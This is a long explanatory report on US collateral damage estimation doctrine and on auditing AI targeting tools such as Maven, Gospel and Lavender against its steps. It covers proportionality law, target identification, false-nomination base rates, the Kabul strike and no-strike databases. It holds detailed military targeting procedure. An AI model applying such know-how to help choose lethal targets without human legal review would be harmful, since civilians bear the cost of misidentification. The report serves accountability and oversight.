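# Checking AI targeting tools against the steps of collateral damage estimation

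## Proportionality, targeting and the purpose of a collateral damage estimate

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the harm that a planned attack will do to civilians and civilian property. Military staffs produce it, and a commander uses it to decide whether to attack, with which weapon, at what hour, and whether someone more senior must make the decision. US forces follow a fixed procedure called collateral damage estimation (CDE), which several allies also teach. The most detailed public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015), which the US government released under freedom of information law.

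Artificial intelligence (AI) software now proposes targets, merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up some steps of the collateral damage estimation procedure. Checking such software requires knowing what a careful human staff would have done at the same point, and the procedure is the closest thing to a written standard for that.

### The legal duties behind the estimate

The law of armed conflict provides the reason for estimating collateral damage. It starts from the principle of distinction, which requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, whose article 51 forbids attacks directed at civilians.

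Distinction alone would do little to protect a family living beside an ammunition depot, because the depot is a lawful target. The family's protection comes from proportionality. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires planners and commanders to refrain from such an attack, and to call it off if the excess becomes apparent later. The test compares the harm a commander could expect with the advantage the commander anticipated, so the outcome alone can neither prove a violation nor excuse a reckless plan. The treaty provides no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military advantage.

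Article 57 also requires precautions. *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center, lists measures ranging from verifying the target and warning civilians to choosing the means and methods of attack. Much of the duty extends only to what is feasible. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that the rules on precautions still set clear standards of conduct, and that their flexible wording allows for inevitable mistakes. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" given the information reasonably available at the time and humanitarian and military considerations. Under that definition, a tool that gives a staff access to more information arguably increases what the staff must consider.

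The United States has never ratified Protocol I, but it accepts comparable duties under customary law and applies them through its own law-of-war policy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that customary law runs parallel to the treaty in both international and non-international conflicts. The wording differs in places. Article 52 of the Protocol limits military objectives to objects that make an "effective contribution to military action", while the 2015 instruction also counts a contribution to the enemy's "war-sustaining capability", which can include economic targets.

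The Joint Chiefs of Staff direct combatant commanders, who head the major US regional and functional commands, to use collateral damage estimation when they evaluate proportionality. They add that the method does not change anyone's legal obligations and can include policy limits stricter than the law. A strike can therefore pass every step and still be unlawful. A court might treat a skipped step as evidence of carelessness, but that alone would not decide the case.

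### From candidate target to strike

A collateral damage estimate is one product of a longer targeting process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides that process into a cycle of six phases, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that the school still taught the same six in August 2026. Suppose an analyst suspects that a warehouse holds rockets.

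1. The commander issues objectives and targeting guidance, which decide whether rocket stores matter at all.
2. Intelligence staff develop the target. They establish what the warehouse is, where it is and what it does for the enemy. Other agencies vet that work, and the staff then validate the target against the law of war, the commander's objectives and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may attack).
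3. Planners compare weapons and other means of achieving the desired effect. A briefing for lawyers, the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), places CDE in this phase.
4. The commander approves the strike or seeks approval from above, and assigns forces to it.
5. The unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out.
6. Staff assess the results, including any harm to civilians.

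The phases overlap in practice. An estimate made in phase three relies on the analysts' work in phase two, including any mistakes, and it goes out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates "perishable" and require staff to identify the target again just before the attack.

Doctrine distinguishes dynamic targeting from deliberate targeting, which deals with known targets that planners have scheduled or placed on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become worth attacking, too late for the current round of planning, usually within the current 24-hour period. For these targets, forces run through a compressed sequence within phase five: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

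Certified analysts in an operations center produce formal estimates. When an opportunity to strike is about to pass, the 2015 instruction permits a field estimate by an air controller on the ground, a forward observer or the aircrew. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe field estimation as "a degraded mode of CDE" that can increase risk. Field estimates are typically spoken, and someone should write them down afterwards. Commanders who allow them should make sure that a certified analyst is in the approval chain, and they typically do not authorize the detailed structural analysis of Level 4. A fast strike can still have a formal estimate, because the method's designers intended a trained analyst to be able to produce one quickly.

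Some attacks have no estimate. The 2015 instruction does not require one for tank guns and other direct-fire weapons on the ground, or for aircraft guns and rockets of up to 105 mm. The method also does not restrict self-defense, including by troops already in contact with the enemy. The legal duties still apply in all these cases, but an investigator may find no worksheet to examine.

### Five questions and five levels

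The method consists of five questions that someone must answer before an attack. Analysts work through them in up to five levels and stop at the first that gives an acceptable result. The table follows the 2015 edition.

| Level | Question | What the analyst does | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | (1) Has someone positively identified the target? (2) Are civilians, protected objects or serious environmental hazards within the weapon's reach? | Confirms identification and legal validity, outlines the target, checks for civilian use, searches the widest hazard area | Almost any conventional weapon |
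| 2. General analysis | (3) Would another weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission? | Searches again, using a radius for precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | (3) continued | Tests a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, under set conditions |
| 4. Refined analysis | (3) continued | Tests blast against the types of building nearby | As Level 3, normally with the explosion below ground or inside the target |
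| 5. Casualty analysis | (4) How many civilian casualties are likely? (5) Would the harm be excessive, and must a higher command decide? | Calculates casualties by day, by night and during special events | The weapon already analyzed, sometimes only at certain hours |

At Levels 1 to 4, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target, using a radius that depends on the weapon. If no civilian or protected object lies inside, the result is "low" and the analysis can end. If one does, the result is "high" and the analyst moves up a level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon shrink the area but can put the mission or friendly forces at greater risk. A "high" result can be final only at Level 5. Some targets, including "dual-use" facilities that serve both soldiers and civilians, need a Level 5 analysis regardless of the distances.

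The fifth question asks whether the harm would be excessive and whether to pass the decision upward. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff introduce Level 5, they write that the casualty estimate answers questions four and five, but they restate only the part of question five about passing the decision upward. The omission is consistent with what the procedure calculates. An analyst can compare a casualty estimate with the casualty cutoff value, the number above which a strike needs higher approval, but no step calculates the value of the military advantage, which is also needed to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

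### Who does the work

Intelligence analysts identify the target, describe the buildings around it and study who uses them. A weapons planner, or "weaponeer", selects a warhead, fuze and aimpoint that should achieve the effect the commander wants. The CDE analyst uses this information to work through the levels. Under the 2015 instruction, this analyst need not identify the target personally but should confirm that someone has, and must stop if nobody has. The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander weighs the estimate with everything else and decides.

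This division of labor lets specialists do what they know best. It also means the person who calculates the harm relies on someone else's identification.

The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) gives CDE analysts five days of training, about 40 hours in total, including 12 hours of practical exercises. Students must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written examination, and anyone who fails either examination must repeat the whole course. Graduates are qualified but not yet ready for operations, because the 2015 instruction also calls for local certification, which includes making accurate estimates under a certified analyst's supervision.

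The 2026 course spends one hour on automation, compared with four hours in the training program in the 2009 Joint Staff briefing. The lesson comes after both examinations, and the Joint Targeting School neither tests it nor requires it for qualification. Local certification may make up for this, since under the 2015 rules it covers proficiency with the tools that a workplace uses. Still, the common course teaches analysts to do the method by hand far more thoroughly than it teaches them to question an automated version of it.

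### An estimate, never ground truth

The figures rest on weapons tests, observations from combat and physics-based computer models. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn analysts and commanders against treating them as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They also note that the method assumes weapons work as designed. It ignores secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored at the target, and passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. The published radii assume rolling terrain and soft soil, and on flat open ground a weapon's effects can reach significantly farther.

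The same instruction calls the method's output "conservative", meaning that it tends to overstate the risk. That is fair for some inputs, such as the radii, which the tables round up. But most of the listed omissions exclude harm from the estimate, so it is conservative only about the dangers that the method models. A tool that reproduces the calculation perfectly will have the same gaps.

### Editions of the instruction

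The rules have changed several times, so the date of a rule matters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) merged two documents from 2007, a manual on estimating damage and an instruction on no-strike policy. A revision followed in October 2012, and a new edition replaced it in December 2015. The 2015 instruction, CJCSI 3160.01B, is easy to confuse with the 2007 manual, CJCSM 3160.01B. The Joint Targeting School now cites CJCSI 3160.01E, dated 31 July 2024.

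Revisions can be substantive. The 2015 edition dropped an analysis of minimum target size from Level 2. It also changed the first question, which concerns positive identification (PID), from "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" in 2009 to "Has PID of the target been established?" The reason was that identification was not primarily the CDE analyst's responsibility. The 2015 text is therefore good evidence of how the method is built but weaker evidence of what any particular rule requires today.

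US allies use much the same method. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from CICDE, the French forces' joint doctrine center, sets out five levels and describes them as "totally interoperable" with the US and NATO procedure. Schools in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands use the American course material, as does one run by NATO.

### Auditing a decision-support tool

A decision-support tool is software that gives people information or recommendations for a decision they formally make. Much of the argument about such tools is over how much of that decision people actually make. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the common view that these systems merely assist human judgment. Drawing on reports about the Israeli military's use of AI since October 2023, they argue that the software increasingly takes part in identifying,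 selecting and nominating targets, and that it could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. If they are right, a commander's signature is weak evidence of how much a person decided.

An audit checks what the tool did against what each step of the procedure requires, not just whether someone signed off. For the Level 1 search for protected places, the 2015 instruction has the analyst identify the objects inside the hazard area and, where imagery is available, look for any that are missing from the no-strike list, the register of protected sites. A tool that plots only the listed sites has done only part of this step, however quickly and accurately it plots them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also require the briefing to the commander to cover the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any technique used to reduce the harm, along with the sources of the supporting information,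 so displaying only a casualty figure does not meet the requirement.

Official checks on software already exist, but in the 2015 edition they mostly cover the tools used in the calculation. A joint technical group on munitions validates the tools that compute or display weapon radii, and accredits those that estimate how much walls and terrain shield people. Software that proposes targets is used before anyone draws a radius, and the validation duty, as worded in 2015, does not cover it.

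## Identifying the target, and the AI tools that propose targets

Level 1 of the collateral damage estimation procedure has eight steps, two of which can end the procedure before anyone draws a hazard area. Step 1 is positive identification of the target, and Step 3 is validation, which confirms that the target is lawful and that attacking it serves the commander's objectives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe Level 1 as the most important and complex part of the method, and identification as the most important step in Level 1. AI tools enter the process at this point by proposing what to attack.

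### What identification and validation require

Positive identification means establishing, to the standard the command requires, that the person or object aimed at is the intended military target. The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing set that standard at "reasonable certainty", without giving a probability. In the 2015 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list evidence that can support an identification, including visual recognition, electronic signals, friend-or-foe systems and biometric data. They leave each combatant command to set its own procedures and requirements.

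In step 2, analysts determine the target's position, draw its outline and work out what each part does. A military base may contain a protected building such as a clinic, which the analysts should separate from the rest of the base at this step.

A correctly identified target can still fail validation. For example, analysts may be right that a building is an enemy barracks, but the rules of engagement may not allow forces to attack it.

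In the Joint Staff's briefing on vetting, intelligence agencies examine a target's identity, location, function and significance, consider what intelligence the force would gain or lose by attacking it, and then vote. The briefing describes a nomination as "Here's a possible target". Reviewers must then ask whether the staff have developed the target, whether the intelligence supports it and whether attacking it would further the commander's objectives. An AI tool that proposes targets produces only the nomination, so a staff that treats its output as an identification has skipped these reviews.

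### How a wrong identification carries forward

Because the CDE analyst does not redo the identification, any mistake in it carries into every later calculation. Suppose analysts mistake a family's farmhouse, alone in a field, for a command post. The CDE analyst finds the identification on file, draws the widest hazard area around the house and sees no other building inside it. Under the 2015 rules the result is "low" at Level 1, which permits almost any conventional weapon. The estimate is zero and omits the family, because the search covers only what surrounds the target. Had the staff recorded the house as dual-use, the rules would have required a casualty estimate that counted everyone inside as civilian unless intelligence showed otherwise.

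The law professor Gregory McNeal makes a similar point in *Guest Post*, on the website Lawfare, using an example with three rooms. A 1,000-pound bomb might kill everyone in Rooms 1 and 2 and spare Room 3. Planners could spare Room 2 as well by using a 500-pound bomb, burying the bomb before it explodes, or detonating it in the far corner of Room 1. If the civilians are in fact in Room 1, the strike kills them despite these precautions.

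### How often misidentification is the cause

The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in a footnote to the method's five questions that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. They base this claim on "operational feedback" and cite no data.

The most specific figures come from McNeal's research on US targeting, which drew on field interviews, training materials and released documents. In US Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East and Afghanistan, fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the method caused civilian casualties. McNeal attributes 70 percent of those cases to failed identification, 22 percent to weapons that malfunctioned, and 8 percent to a conscious decision that the military advantage outweighed the harm. By these figures, failed identification led to civilian casualties in fewer than 7 of every 1,000 such operations.

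McNeal's summaries do not give the number of incidents behind these percentages, so 70 percent could describe ten cases or several hundred. The summaries also do not name the dataset, and the percentages do not appear in the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing. McNeal's personal website lists key findings from *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* and introduces the percentages with "When collateral damage has occurred", which a reader could take to cover every US strike. However, the percentages exclude emergency air support for troops under fire. McNeal writes that one command had found civilian casualties in those operations more likely when aircraft struck compounds.

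Two studies with a broader scope agree on the direction. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a lessons paper from Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, a division of the Joint Staff, identifies misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. It adds that the US military had put considerable effort into reducing collateral damage around correctly identified targets but had given misidentification less attention. A 2018 study by CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. The two studies are not independent, because a CNA analyst wrote the 2013 paper.

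| Source | What it counts | Share due to misidentification |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Collateral damage incidents, period not given | "Most" |
| McNeal | Harmful incidents in pre-planned CENTCOM operations that followed the method | 70 percent |
| Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis | Civilian casualties in Afghanistan | Primary cause, no figure |
| CNA | All US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan | About half |

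A share of incidents can differ widely from a share of casualties, because one mistaken strike on a wedding is a single incident but can cause dozens of casualties. The settings also differ, since Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that misidentification often happened in self-defense, when troops read someone's behavior as hostile. Many such decisions never went through a formal estimate. In CNA's examples, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter, and a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children, believing it was preventing an attack.

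The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) examined the military's own casualty assessments and found few documented efforts to identify root causes. The claim that misidentification is a leading cause seems well supported, but the 70 percent figure is too poorly documented to apply to another war. None of these figures measures errors in targets that software proposed.

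### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike killed ten members of one family in Kabul, including seven children. People, not software, had picked the target. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack by the Afghan branch of Islamic State. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla and a compound they believed the group used.

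Drone crews found a white Corolla and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organization. The observers saw him make several stops and, with other men, load containers into the car. They judged that the containers held explosives. The New York Times later obtained security-camera footage of Ahmadi filling containers with water at the office. The missile struck as Ahmadi arrived home.

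General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of CENTCOM, acknowledged on 17 September that the strike was a mistake. In November, Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported from a separate inquiry that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to fit new information to a belief already held. White Corollas are common in Kabul, but once the observers had settled on this one, they read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack.

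Said also found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss in real time. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, lists target misidentification separately from failure to detect civilians. This distinction is right, because the Kabul team made both errors and each needs its own remedy. Software that spots people might have flagged the child, but it would not have shown that the driver was an aid worker. Said recommended a review of how strike teams check for civilians, and measures against confirmation bias, such as assigning someone in the room to challenge the prevailing interpretation.

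The military held nobody accountable for the strike. PBS NewsHour's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* discussed that decision with Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst who wrote the 2013 lessons paper. The military had treated the strike as self-defense against an imminent attack, so it falls outside the pre-planned operations in McNeal's figures. McKenzie said the team had no time to study the pattern of life, meaning who used a place and when.

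From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan moved some of the work of identifying targets to the planning stage, where analysts had time to study the pattern of life and establish what normal civilian activity looked like. CNA found that this and other changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the mission. It recommends that states explore AI for pattern-of-life analysis, which is a different use from nominating more targets.

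### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a think-tank guide from 2026, distinguishes the platform from the detection models also called Maven. The models find objects in imagery, and the platform combines their output with other intelligence and links it to the forces that could attack.

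The inputs include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Computer-vision models search the imagery and mark possible targets with a yellow box, and users can accept or correct the labels. From the same screen, a user can select a detected target and compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options. Users compare them on operational constraints such as time to strike, distance and fuel, according to CSIS. A collateral damage estimate would also require checking the warhead, the fuze and the buildings nearby.

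Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Removing that work saves time and prevents copying errors, but it arguably also removes some occasions when a second person had to look at the detection and ask what it was.

A large language model, software that interprets and produces text, works on top of these functions. Palantir supplied Anthropic's Claude for this purpose. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. Users can also ask the system questions in ordinary language. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says commanders can also generate target lists by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Klare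 does not attribute that description to an official. If it is accurate, the model helps validate targets as well as find objects, because judging importance is part of deciding whether a target serves the commander's objectives.

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. Tests of one language model are poor evidence about its replacement, so a change of model matters when checking the tool.

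### How fast the system works

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said during the 2026 Iran war that AI tools let forces sift vast amounts of data in seconds. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS writes that Maven helped with these strikes and calls the rate ten times what was possible before Maven. These figures don't show how many targets the software found and how many were already in military files.

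Officials have made larger claims about capacity. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then headed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". An unnamed official at the agency told Manson that language models had made it possible to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, repeats that figure. Five thousand a day is almost fifteen times the average daily rate in Iran, so the figure is better read as an estimate of what the system could do than as a record of actual strikes.

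In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor or quality of judgment. Its evidence covers output and staffing but includes no error rate.

### How accurate the system is

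Early versions of Maven made odd mistakes, labeling clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017 and mistaking trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan the next year. By 2024, most accounts quoted a test in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* reports those figures. The figures are historical, since both the models and the data have changed.

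The newer publications mostly describe older deployments. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms made errors because of snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Long after the system arrived there, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometer assessed. At that rate, people would have to reject 1,000 false detections in a search of 100 square kilometers.

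Sources disagree about accuracy in deserts. According to the 2024 account, Maven's training data emphasized deserts and it did worse elsewhere. Shabibi and Croft (2026), in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, write that accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can abruptly change the landscape. They give no date for the figure. The accounts could both be true if they describe different models, which is a reason to ask for results from the same terrain and season as the planned operation.

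Some evidence also favors the system. As US forces prepared one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. This suggests that a detector can help protect civilians if someone sets it to detect them, though one clip proves little about average performance.

Recognizing an object is a narrower task than identifying a target. A model may correctly label a truck without anyone knowing whose it is. It may also correctly label a building but miss a change in its use. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, illustrates this danger. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school had once stood inside a naval compound's perimeter.

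### Why a good detector can produce mostly false targets

A detection rate is the share of real targets that a tool finds, but a commander who receives a nomination needs to know how likely it is to be correct. That likelihood depends heavily on how rare real targets are among everything the tool examines.

Take an invented case. A tool examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers. It detects 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It therefore nominates 90 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 ordinary vehicles. Of its 288 nominations, 90 are correct, or 31 percent. In general:

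share correct = (detection rate × real targets) ÷ (detection rate × real targets + false-alarm rate × non-targets)

Changing one number at a time shows what matters.

| Invented case | Correct nominations | False nominations | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Detection rises to 99% | 99 | 198 | 33% |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
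| 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers | 900 | 180 | 83% |

Cutting false alarms or searching where launchers are common greatly increases the share of nominations that are correct, while finding more of the launchers barely increases it. That share can also fall as a campaign succeeds. If the force destroys 80 of the 100 launchers and runs the tool again, the tool will find about 18 of the remaining 20 and still flag 198 ordinary vehicles, so about 8 percent of its nominations will be correct.

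A nomination is not a strike, however, and Maven combines many sources. Suppose a second sensor checks the original 288 nominations, with the same error rates and independent errors. About 81 launchers and 4 ordinary vehicles would pass both tests, so 95 percent of the final list would be correct. That accuracy depends largely on the errors being independent. Two cameras that photograph the same pipe on the same truck may both misidentify it as a rocket. In Kabul, eight more hours of observation added little protection because the observers interpreted each new sighting in light of their first judgment.

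To calculate the share for a real tool, a command would have to keep records of the nominations that reviewers rejected as well as those that led to strikes. It would also need to determine whether a sample of them was correct, using evidence other than the tool's own.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military has used AI to help choose targets in Gaza, though how far it relies on the software is disputed. One tool, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Another, Lavender, marks individual people as suspected members of armed groups, according to press reports.

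In November 2023 the Israeli military said that the Gospel extracts intelligence automatically and gives a recommendation to a human analyst, with the aim of a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. A match is an imperfect measure of quality, because the analyst may have followed the software or both may have relied on the same bad intelligence. Israeli officers quoted in the press have compared the system to a "mass assassination factory", as Shabibi and Croft recount.

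Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had at one stage marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person. They also said the army had approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system right about 90 percent of the time.

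This 90 percent is a share of nominations, not a detection rate like the 90 percent in the invented case, so it is closer to the number a commander needs. If it held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked wrongly. It might not hold, because a list grows by adding people with weaker links. The check also tested affiliation with a group, which does not settle whether someone is a lawful target. A civil servant in a Hamas-run ministry, for example, is ordinarily a civilian. Identifying a person under the US procedure would require more, including evidence just before the strike that the person is where the weapon will land.

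The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying in April 2024 that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own directives. The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to, because a database that combines signs of membership could produce a ranked list without anyone calling the result an identification. Settling the dispute would require records of what the software displayed, what analysts checked and how often they disagreed with it.

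### Whether anyone can tell that AI proposed a target

The United States may lack comparable records. On 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that the military had been using computer vision to identify possible threats, and Bloomberg linked this work to the strikes. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

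When Shabibi and Croft asked about the case, a CENTCOM spokesperson first said an internal investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described. Both statements could be true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars, the monitoring group that took part in the reporting, has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

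Whitworth said in 2025 that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had begun attaching a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure would have to stay with the target through vetting, validation and the collateral damage estimate to help a later investigator. Without it, a command cannot count how many of its misidentifications began with an AI-generated suggestion.

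## No-strike lists, target databases and the age of the imagery

Once staff have identified a target, they need to know whether it, or anything else within the weapon's reach, is a protected place. They start with the no-strike list, which covers sites that forces may not attack unless a commander formally changes a site's status. Each US regional command maintains a list for its own area. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require these lists to be kept in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official US record of facilities and their functions. Staff also use MIDB to develop targets, so one wrong entry can affect both the target list and the no-strike list.

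### How a site gets onto the list

Suppose a clinic opens in a town where US forces expect to operate. Under the 2015 instruction, it reaches the list in six stages.

1. **Nomination.** Someone reports the clinic. This could be an analyst, a military unit, an ally or another government department. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect some reports to arrive by phone, fax, email or personal visit. A full report includes the name, coordinates and outline of the site, the number of people there and, if known, their working hours.
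2. **Function code.** The nominator assigns a five-digit number that describes what the site does. Medical clinics are 43420, hospitals 43410, and primary and secondary schools 49610. The code routes the nomination to the analysts responsible for that kind of site, and it later determines which database searches will find the clinic.
3. **Map outline.** Analysts draw the clinic's boundary, as accurately as they would for a target. Coordinates from coarse imagery, with a resolution of five or ten meters, are not good enough for automated estimation tools.
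4. **Verification.** The responsible analysts confirm the code and approve the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs MIDB, looks for common faults such as coordinates that mark only the city center, or two identification numbers for one site. If the clinic is in danger, the command can list it first and verify it afterwards.
5. **Approval.** The regional commander is responsible for approving the list, which staff should first coordinate with lawyers, civil affairs officers and allied liaison officers.
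6. **Distribution.** The list goes out mainly through MIDB. Units and allies without access receive it by email, web posting or military message.

Analysts use the target list, if one exists, to decide where to look for protected sites. Otherwise they follow geographic priorities set by the command, which rank the national capital first among urban areas and towns of 20,000 people or fewer last. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a small-town school near an unexpected target may have no entry on the no-strike list.

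### The two categories of protected site

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected facilities into two categories by sensitivity. Category I, the more sensitive, includes schools, military and civilian hospitals, places of worship, cultural sites, embassies, aid organizations, refugee camps and prisons. It also includes dams whose destruction could flood civilian areas and plants that could release toxic chemicals.

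Category II covers the remaining protected facilities, including homes, hotels, markets, stadiums, power stations, banks and food stores. The ranking does not reflect how many people might be inside, since a large apartment building is in Category II and a small museum is in Category I.

Staff can start a no-strike list by querying MIDB for a core set of function codes, nearly all from Category I. The query returns schools and hospitals but not homes, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the result "rudimentary". Commands can add codes. Homes missing from the list still count in the collateral damage estimate, so anyone checking an automated search tool should ask which codes it searches for.

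### How a site loses its protection

A school can lose its protected status if fighters use it to store weapons. The command then adds a second database record with a military function code, moves the site from the no-strike list to the target list, and documents the time and the reason. Normally only the regional commander or a designated representative can approve the change. For a hospital, the First Geneva Convention also requires a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply before protection ends.

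The 2015 instruction lets forces attack a site before updating the lists if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it.

The original protected code stays in MIDB beside the military one. If the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use after 12 months, commands should work with the responsible analysts to delete the protected record and leave only the military one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews, and analysts should keep the deleted entry under review. But if fighters leave a school after its protected record has been deleted and the pupils return, the database will still list it as a military site until someone notices.

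### Four rules that an auditor can test

Four rules from the 2015 edition leave evidence that an auditor can look for.

| Rule | Evidence to look for | Error that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check every target against the latest no-strike list before attack | Version and time of the list | A protected site with no entry or the wrong code |
| Compare the target list and the no-strike list whenever either changes | A dated comparison after each change | A mistake in a record behind both lists |
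| Presume that protected sites on a military base are protected unless someone confirms otherwise | A separate entry and outline for each site, and the basis for any exception | A site that nobody has separated from the base |
| Use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver | Date of each image, and any waiver | A change of use that nobody spotted in a recent image |

The difficulty with the first rule is knowing which list is the latest. Staff can save a no-strike list as a file and display it as a layer on a command system's map, so several copies may be in use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff specify the minimum contents of each entry, which include its function code, its coordinates and the method used to derive them, but not the date when someone last reviewed the site. A user can therefore have today's list without knowing that an entry is based on ten-year-old evidence.

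Under the rule about military bases, a clinic or school on a base is presumed to be civilian unless someone shows that it is military. The presumption does not apply to the rest of the base. Staff must give each such building its own outline and function code. The building may share an identification number with the base, in which case the function code, a suffix and usually the name tell them apart. Software that matches records by number alone could merge the clinic's record with the base's.

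The imagery rule, worded as "should" rather than "must", sets a 90-day age limit for images used in a collateral damage estimate. The joint force commander or a formally designated representative can extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change among the protected objects in the area. Staff who have not looked at the area recently will also have no sign of change, so the extension should rest on some positive evidence that the objects have not changed. An image older than the limit is arguably one of the uncertainties that staff must explain to the commander, as an added risk.

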